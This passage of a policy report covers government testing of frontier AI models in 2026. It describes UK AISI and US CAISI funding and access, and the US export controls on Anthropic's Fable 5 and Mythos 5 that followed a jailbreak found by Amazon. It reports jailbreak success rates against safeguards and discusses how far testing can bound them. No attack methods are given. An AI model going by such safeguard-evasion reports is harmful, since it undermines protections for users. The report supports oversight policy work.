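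The US government then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Tech Policy Press, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's. But AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before Politico's report, so the gap was probably closer to six weeks.

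METR, which has no official status, had 10 business days with each of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, while AISI had no time with either before launch. In September, AISI had the expertise and money but lacked permission because a foreign government objected. No reports indicate that the companies themselves objected.

### The argument for consent

One argument for the voluntary approach is speed. AISI began testing within months of the first plans for it, while the EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable powers. A statute would also have had to define which models AISI could test and when. A definition written in 2023 might not have covered the agents that caused trouble in 2026, and a voluntary agreement is much easier to update than a statute.

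They can also argue that companies are more candid with a tester that cannot fine them. If an engineer's frank answer might become evidence in a case, the company's lawyers will want to approve it first. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. A developer has good reason to want to know about them before criminals find them.

There is strong evidence that voluntary cooperation is fast, but the evidence that it makes developers candid is more ambiguous. After the summer's break-ins, the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. The prospect of fines may have made the companies cautious, but it is at least as likely that developers tend to stop volunteering information when it becomes awkward for them. Voluntary cooperation works best when the developer also wants to know the answer,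 as with a flaw in its safeguards, and is much less reliable when a bad result could delay a launch.

A tester that depends on companies for access to their models has a reason to avoid offending them. METR has left out unflattering claims partly for that reason, and AISI must face some of the same pressure. The wider government also has ties to the companies. The October package that gave AISI £120 million included a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees. There is no sign that this has happened at AISI, which published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra while its access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt.

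A legal power to test would help less than it first appears. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers when it withheld the model. Such a law would have had more effect on Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, if the companies wanted British customers from launch day. Even then, they would have had to choose between a British law and an American request, and most would probably have delayed their UK launch rather than defy the White House. The law would be more useful in the ordinary case, where a company itself decides against testing.

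### No bill on testing

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, AISI still has no power to compel access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would take legislation.

Burnham addressed the subject more directly on 30 November, when he answered questions from a committee of senior MPs. He quoted AISI's letter, which he had received the day before, and set out four principles for an international agreement he hopes to reach during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and he suggested that they might work inside the companies. Byrne (2026), one of the MPs questioning him, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI's advice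 had reached Parliament as government policy within about a day, which few regulators could match.

Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading developers and that some of them thought intervention was needed, but he did not announce a law requiring companies to accept the principles. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation.

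The government did promise that day to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced a year earlier. The Bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's summary of the Bill includes no requirement for developers to submit models for testing.

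The pace of the technology does not easily explain this delay. British ministers have employed some of the world's best-informed AI testers since 2023, so they have had less reason than most governments to wait for expertise. They may have judged that a law would endanger the access AISI already had, or would annoy a US administration that had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules. Those are political judgments, and the first looked stronger before September, when AISI lost its access anyway.

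## The US testing centre CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. Like AISI, it tests frontier models with developers' agreement and cannot give them orders. CAISI ought to be the best-placed public tester in the world, because most of the leading developers are in the United States. But it has at most about a sixth of AISI's budget, it lost two directors in 2026, and in June the administration told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

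### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it the following year. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn it into CAISI. It stayed inside NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST (2025). The new mandate put more emphasis on national security and foreign models.

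In autumn 2026 the administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The centre's work has changed less than its names. It still arranges voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also lists the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task fits poorly with testing, because foreign regulators are among those who could make most use of the results.

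### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force on renegotiated terms. This brought the number of companies with agreements to five, not including Meta.

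The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI can also test in classified settings, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. AISI's total of more than 30 is a count of models, not evaluations, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

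Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but testing continued. Nobody has to act on the test results, and they seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

Transformer also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because it is smaller, or it may have reported its findings privately.

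### Money, staff and directors

CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Comparisons with AISI's budget differ mainly because some leave out the loan. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer counts $15 million and reports that AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

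There does not seem to be an official CAISI headcount for 2026. Transformer reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI still employed about 250 people, CAISI had at most about 80. CAISI's staff include well-known specialists such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

CAISI is probably smaller than AISI mainly because it lacks the budget for more posts, rather than because of pay. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly the top salary in AISI's August advertisement. NIST also has special powers to pay senior researchers more.

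CAISI's leadership problems were largely political. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A shortage of talent cannot explain his departure, since the government had already recruited him. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after being selected. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as acting director.

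CAISI gets some extra capacity from outside partners. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes. CAISI chose the subject, and Scale built much of the test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the roughly 30 frontier models tested were generally 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

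The partnership began in February 2025, so its first test took 20 months to appear. The partnership also poses a risk to CAISI's independence, because Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

Congress could make CAISI's position more secure by establishing it in law. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. An earlier draft of a broader AI bill would have authorised $100 million for CAISI. Some members wanted to authorise closer to that sum, but a House rule kept them from going above $20 million, according to Transformer. That is less than the $27 million the President had requested for 2027.

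### What the job would cost

IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the administration had already given CAISI, mostly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It consulted evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with AISI's. IFP estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would need up to $84 million a year. A minimal version would need $26 million a year and could run basic tests, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners.

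| Task | Yearly cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Researchers, hackathons and joint work with DARPA, the military research agency |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for weapons risks and backdoors, and standards for security and incident response |
| Monitor AI and run tests | $13.7 million | Regular tests of US and foreign models, and analysis of international competition |
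| Share findings and work with others | $10.2 million | Work with industry and on international standards |
| Everything else | About $32 million | Leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing |

IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overheads. It then adds 10% of the result for contractors and 8% for computing:

total = staff costs × 1.10 × 1.18

A total of $84 million therefore implies staff costs of about $65 million. At IFP's flat rate of about $350,000 per person, including overheads such as benefits and office space, that would pay for roughly 185 people, more than twice CAISI's probable size. Less than $6 million would go to computing. These figures are rough because, as IFP acknowledges, a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

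The government could probably raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST has discretion over about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. The increase would take about 9% of that discretionary money, and NIST's other laboratories would lose that amount.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from about mid-2025, proposes a larger role for CAISI. The expanded centre, "CAISI+", would study the most extreme risks and warn the President directly in an emergency. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, a range that includes IFP's estimate. The main difference from IFP's proposal is a further $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. The memo also calls for a highly secure computing facility, which IFP's costing does not include.

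### Why secure computing is a separate problem

Testers can do a lot through an API, but some tests require the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. To examine the weights directly, CAISI would have to run a copy of the model on machines it controls, and anyone who stole that copy would have the whole model.

The government also has secrets to protect when tests are classified. A test of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon may contain secret information in both the questions and the correct answers. The government can't send this information to a company's servers, so the model has to run in a classified facility operated by people with security clearances.

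The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Protecting them is harder. The memo calls for "Security Level 5", a standard from the research organisation RAND for systems meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It cites a finding by researchers at Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, that no existing data centre or AI lab was secure enough. Some of the necessary protection would therefore have to be invented first.

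This takes time as well as money. Under the memo's schedule, construction would begin 12 to 18 months after the decision to go ahead, and CAISI+ would reach full capacity after 18 months or more. At METR's latest rate, models' time horizons grow 32-fold in 18 months. A government that waited to build until it urgently needed to examine a model in this way would start much too late.

The memo suggests that CAISI could use the Department of Energy's laboratories for less sensitive tests, and for classified ones until the new facility is ready. Another option is software that keeps both the model and the test questions private. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on such methods. If they work well enough, CAISI might need to hold far fewer copies of models.

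The administration has also given much of the classified work to agencies that already have secure facilities. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The only evaluations that CAISI's current task list mentions it leading are "unclassified evaluations". This division makes sense if secure buildings are the scarcest resource, but it could keep some of the government's best AI specialists from working on the most sensitive tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

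### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the executive order. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a reasonable national-security case for secrecy. A report that names a model and describes the attacks it does best could help criminals choose their tools. It could also show foreign governments what American testers look for. Companies might hesitate to hand over versions without safeguards if the results would be public. Published test questions can also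 end up in training data and make later scores misleading, which is why Scale keeps DualChem's questions private.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 30 June 2026). Budd argued that public findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the two bodies to work together.

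The security concerns justify withholding test questions, attack methods and some detailed results. They are a weaker reason to withhold every conclusion, especially when AISI and the developers publish findings about the same models.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compares a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with the leading American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards disabled. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The report doesn't name those American models. This is one possible compromise, since defenders can see how far the technology has advanced without attackers learning which model to choose.

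### What outsiders lose and keep

The centre has continued to publish some research since the June instruction, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models from after the instruction, as well as guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The list has no new assessment devoted to an American model.

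Few such reports were public to begin with. The US and UK institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation in 2024, but most of the model assessments on the list are of Chinese systems. The great majority of CAISI's 40-plus evaluations had therefore probably stayed private before June. The instruction may have reduced the reports outsiders were used to receiving less than the reports they might have received from the new agreements.

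The assessments of Chinese models show how quickly a small public tester can report on a model when it is free to publish. CAISI (2026) finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 22 days after the model's release and published a summary nine days later. AISI and CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 took only a week, but it was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

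CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. It found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The comparison uses a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI publishes its results and explains its methods, so other researchers can question the choice of tasks and see how uncertain an estimate is.

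Companies use these reports as well. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cited it alongside Anthropic's own tests, which had found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so readers had good reason to want a government assessment of the same model. Customers who want to check Anthropic's claims about Claude can't currently get such an assessment from CAISI.

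AISI probably loses the least from the halt of any foreign body. It has an agreement to share research and testing with CAISI, and the two published their Kimi K3 report more than a month after the halt. The EU's AI Office depends heavily on developers' own documents, so it would gain more from published American results. Some findings may still reach it indirectly, because in August it asked companies what they had done with outsiders' safety recommendations.

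Without published results, the public has little evidence for judging CAISI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the industry, while supporters think closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money. Foreign regulators also have reason to be cautious about a public record that names Chinese models and leaves American ones anonymous, even if every report in it is accurate. Members of Congress began asking in August why reports on some systems had stopped. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

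## The US government's intervention of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer within five hours. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of such models and disclaimed any licensing system. The EU's AI Office, by comparison, sent its first questions 22 days after gaining its powers. The Commerce Department could move quickly because it used an existing law, but it published no reasons and gave Anthropic no ordinary way to appeal.

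### Mythos and an unready government

Anthropic released the first Mythos model in April 2026. It could independently find unknown software flaws and combine them into a working attack, which made it useful to both defenders and attackers. As Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026), Anthropic coordinated with US security agencies and first gave access to 12 technology and financial companies so that they could repair their own systems. About 40 more US software companies then joined this programme, called Glasswing.

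The government struggled to keep track of who had access. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If so, officials were considering the controls before they had the evidence that later triggered them.

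No federal law required Anthropic to submit Mythos for testing. CAISI had a small budget and lost its new director that month. The White House prepared an executive order on AI security but abruptly postponed it in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Just Security attributes the postponement to worries that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. This part of the delay was a political choice, since the text was ready to sign.

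OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos. Officials later treated Mythos as uniquely dangerous, but Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 could also find the flaws that had alarmed them. The government could have answered that argument if it had published its own comparison of the two models.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

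- ask the government whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the early access to strengthen their defences

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would therefore fall outside the framework. The order provided no new money, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

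The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the government could have access for more than 30 days before the public does. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that the government treated unfairly under the framework could not sue for breach of it.

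### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards.

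On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Accounts differ on whether the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the problem during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), cites a person who said Amazon was responding to a request. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios.

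Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut the models down for everyone.

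### The return of Fable and the delay to GPT-5.6

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official as saying that CAISI and the NSA found the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

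Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Another developer could not learn from that phrase what Anthropic had changed or how much change was enough to get the controls lifted.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, ending a 13-day restriction.

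### Why a letter was enough

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Under its regulations, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The department regularly uses these letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

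The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to France. By combining the two provisions, Lutnick could immediately restrict one company, and the restriction applied to people inside the United States.

An ordinary federal rule takes much longer, often more than a year, because the agency has to publish a draft, collect comments and respond to them. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from those steps and from the usual form of judicial review. A new statute would have taken even longer. The government sent the letter about a day after Jassy's warning, but it had to regulate a chatbot under a law written mainly for things that cross borders.

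The letter fit its legal basis poorly. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country.

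The department also had to treat using a model as receiving an export. But it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers (distillation). Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the same regulations do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the US as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of copying therefore seems a weak basis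 for calling every answer an export.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls about a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### What the decision rested on

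The findings of the government's own testers seem to have mattered little. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its director, Chris Fall, reportedly briefed officials or received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people with access to the President, including his AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention, but it is unclear from the account whether those tests came before the letter.

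Much of what the public knows about 11 and 12 June comes from people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable | David Sacks | Yes |
| Controls were a last resort after hours of talks | White House officials, to Politico | No |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes and no details of the threat | A source at Anthropic | No, though Anthropic's statement confirms that the letter gave no specifics |
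| A Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak | Sources cited by Semafor | No, and their evidence is unknown |
| The jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other models could find | Anthropic | Yes |
| CAISI and the NSA rejected the first fixes | A US official, to Axios | No |

An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). This makes the Semafor claim a weak explanation for the decision, unless officials were withholding intelligence.

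Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that defenders normally ask. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. Other security experts made a similar argument in an open letter. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and officials may have had classified evidence that she did not see.

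If the US official's account is right, CAISI and the NSA also found something worth fixing after a closer look. The decision may therefore have been reasonable, but little public evidence supports it. A lack of information was only part of the government's problem. It had people who could test the claim, but senior officials acted before testing could settle the dispute.

### What testers can do in 30 days

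Published evaluations give a fair idea of what can be done in the order's 30-day window. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that access works from the first day.

| Work | Time it took or needs | Fits into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hacking tests of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI | One week | Yes |
| METR's measurement of a model's time horizon | At least one to two weeks | Yes |
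| METR's limited tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | Yes |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | 22 days, plus nine to publish | Yes, without publication |
| Testing period in the EU's Code of Practice | At least 20 business days | Only just |
| METR's study of internal AI use at four companies | A month of assessment, then nine weeks to publish | No |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins | Eight weeks at first | No |
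| Building a secure facility to test model weights | More than a year | No |

Trials with people would also be difficult. To learn whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit two groups, give one the model and let both work for weeks. They could do some of this with an earlier version of the model, but the results might not apply to the final version.

Thirty days is enough to discover many dangerous abilities but not to prove that safeguards will hold. Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is given by:

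(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even if all 3,000 test attacks fail, the true success rate could still be 0.1%. If attackers made a million attempts, about 1,000 might succeed. Tripling the testing time to 90 days would only cut the upper limit on the rate to a third, and real attackers may try methods that the testers never thought of. In June, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but that it expected somebody eventually would.

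Testers cannot show that a model has no jailbreaks, so they need to judge how much harm a jailbreak allows. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan suggest that officials first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. Politico reported that by 18 June the two sides were working on a way to decide which jailbreaks were serious. Such a standard would have been much more useful before the launch.

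A longer window also has a drawback. At METR's latest rate, models' time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.2 in 30 days and 1.8 in 90. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* argues that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, so the next model might be ready before the government had finished reviewing the last. The Congressional Research Service, however, warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

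The number of qualified staff may matter more than the number of days. In June, CAISI, the NSA and several other agencies spent nearly three weeks on one company's safeguards, with a known problem to work on. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. The government would need many more testers to give each of those models the attention it gave Fable.

### Whether this is a licensing system

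Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. By then, critics had concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. When Trump signed the June order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, called it an involuntary system of preapproval. The writer later argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this.

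The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. Two weeks after the government forced one developer to withdraw its models, OpenAI accepted a request to limit its own launch. Even without a legal order, OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

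The opposing argument is that no law requires a developer to seek approval. The June order disclaims any such requirement, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. A developer that released a covered model without asking would not automatically break the law. The government would need a legal basis to stop the release, and a court might reject that basis.

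"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of the period from the shutdown on 12 June to OpenAI's public launch on 9 July. Anthropic restored Fable, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, only after officials had agreed. How the system has worked since August is less clear, because the rules are secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who can read it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had practical consequences in September, when AISI lost early access to new American models.

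### Secrecy and the case for discretion

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

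The refusal, dated 30 October, covered all 30 records officials found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long. Another 28, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. So the government was still helping to decide who could use unreleased models well after the emergency had ended.

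The government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also said that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. These are serious reasons to withhold names, test scores and the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes "covered", since an attacker could use all of them. They are less convincing as reasons to withhold the whole framework, because officials could probably publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object without revealing a model's weaknesses.

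The case for discretion is stronger in the first hours of an emergency. If a public model can help intruders break into banks, they could keep using it during a month of hearings. A fixed rule might also have missed a danger that nobody had foreseen. Officials say they tried persuasion first, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Even the Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

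Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argued that the June intervention met none of those conditions. It added that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it complied with the order while disputing it.

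The lack of reasons harmed others besides Anthropic. British hospitals and companies lost a tool they were using, according to Al Carns, a British MP. French politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed its own models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that it might discourage developers from being open with the government, which voluntary testing depends on. Many people also suspected revenge, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but there were no published findings to support his denial.

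Most of these harms came from what the government did after the first day. It could have acted on the evening of 12 June and still given Anthropic written findings the following week, when the company's engineers were discussing the same evidence with CAISI and the NSA. It could also have exempted the company's foreign employees within days instead of two weeks. Soon after the order, an independent reviewer could have checked whether the danger justified the shutdown, without delaying it.

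## California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it

California's main law on frontier models is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency managers and send them summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own rules. California has no body like the EU's AI Office or the UK's AISI.

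### A compromise after a veto

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits and a "kill switch", and made them more clearly liable for harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it could restrict innovation. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that offered transparency in place of regulatory control.

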